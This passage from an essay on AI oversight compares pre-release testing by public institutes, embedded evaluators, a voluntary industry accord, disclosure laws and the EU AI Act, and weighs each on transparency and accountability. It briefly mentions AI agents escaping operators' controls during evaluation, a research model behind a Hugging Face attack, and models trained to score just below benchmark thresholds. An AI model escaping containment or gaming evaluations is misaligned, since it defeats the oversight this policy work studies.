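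Some secrecy makes sense. A developer that knew the benchmark could train a model to score just below the threshold, and thieves could use a public list of partners to work out where to look for an unreleased model. But neither concern justifies hiding how long a review can take, who makes the decision, or how a company can appeal. Secrecy on those points makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. If a covered model later helped to shut down a power grid, outsiders could not tell whether officials had missed the danger, noticed and accepted it, or never tested the model.

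### Public institutes and embedded evaluators

Governments also test models without deciding who gets access to them. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let CAISI examine their new models before release, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later did the same. By the time those three joined, CAISI had completed about 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. According to Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*, a Romanian news report, the authorities did not name the models. Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work, also by voluntary agreement.

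A public institute doesn't need a developer's fees, so it has less reason than a private auditor to be lenient. But it needs the developer's permission to see an unreleased model and its own government's permission to publish. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to the administration about reports that CAISI had orders to stop publishing its findings. He asked that it keep publishing as much as possible because other researchers and businesses rely on the results, citing as an example its work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Any ban seems to have been incomplete, since CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, is public.

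Tests before release also miss models that a company never intends to release, such as the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Embedded evaluators are meant to fill this gap. They would work inside a company for an extended period and could see training runs and internal use as well as finished products. When Amodei proposed them in September as part of his call for a slower pace, Anthropic promised to admit them immediately.

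How much embedded evaluators achieve will depend on their contracts. OpenAI's partners in the GPT-2 research needed the company's written approval to publish. An embedded evaluator with a similar contract could warn the developer, but not the people in danger. To be useful to outsiders, evaluators would need the right to report serious risks to a regulator without the developer's permission. They should also move between developers' offices every so often, because people who work beside the same engineers for years may adopt their optimism.

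### Auditors and disclosure laws

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a voluntary accord. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to check it again, and send the reports to an independent committee of its board. The accord adds no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the accord with the June order because the government now seemed to prefer that companies police themselves.

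On December 3 the companies agreed with the administration to hire an external auditor by December 31 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The auditors could start work a month before there are any agreed standards to audit against. Financial auditors check a company's accounts against rules written by others. Under the accord, the AI companies agree on standards among themselves, choose their own auditors, and receive the results through their own boards. The board committee could still be a useful check if it were willing to delay a profitable product.

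In October, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' controls during training or evaluation. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the practices include notifying the government and confirming that the agents are contained before they resume work.

California and New York have made some disclosure compulsory. Under California's SB 53, transparency reports must summarise the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and state how far outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act will add reporting duties in 2027. These laws give outsiders more to read, and a developer that publishes false claims takes a legal risk. But developers don't need either state's approval to release a model, so they still decide when to release it and to whom.

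The European Union has more power over developers. Its AI Act requires safety testing and incident reporting for the most powerful models, with significant penalties for companies that don't comply. The European Commission can also demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It would normally use this power after release. A recall may still work then for a hosted model, but it can't bring back weights that people have already downloaded.

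### Evidence without power, and power without evidence

The table applies the four questions to the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Can outsiders check the evidence? | Can they change the decision? | Who goes without access? | Who answers for a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's tiers | Partly, from published tests | No | Applicants the developer rejects or overlooks | The developer, mainly through lost business |
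| Federal clearing of trusted partners | No | Only through Congress or the courts | Organisations without an existing contract | Unclear, since the criteria are secret |
| Export-control directive | No | Only through the courts, and too slowly in June | In June, every user | The government, if somebody sues |
| Testing by a public institute | If the government allows publication | No, the institute only advises | Nobody, unless the developer acts on the results | The developer |
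| Voluntary accord | If the company publishes the audit | The company's board can | The company decides | The company's board |
| EU AI Act | Regulators can, the public only partly | The European Commission can | Everyone in the EU, after a withdrawal | The developer, through fines |

In the United States, developers publish test results and usually decide on the release themselves. CAISI also publishes test results but has no power over a release, while the officials who can cut off access to a model publish almost nothing. Others can use the results from developers and CAISI to argue about a model's dangers. When the June directive cut off everyone's access to two models, officials didn't release enough information for anyone to dispute the decision.

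It would help to separate testing a model from choosing its users, because an agency that can measure hacking ability isn't necessarily good at deciding whether a rural hospital needs a model more than a bank does. The neutral release board proposed in 2021 would suit the task of choosing users. It could publish its criteria, reserve places for small organisations and hear complaints from rejected applicants. It would have no veto, so a regulator would still have to decide whether a model was too dangerous to release.

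Much of the secrecy could also be temporary, as it is for software flaws. Once a restricted stage ends, the government could publish its test results, its reasons and, where customers agree, the names of the first users. GPT-5.6 has been on general sale since July 9, so listing the organisations that had it in June can no longer help anyone steal it before release.
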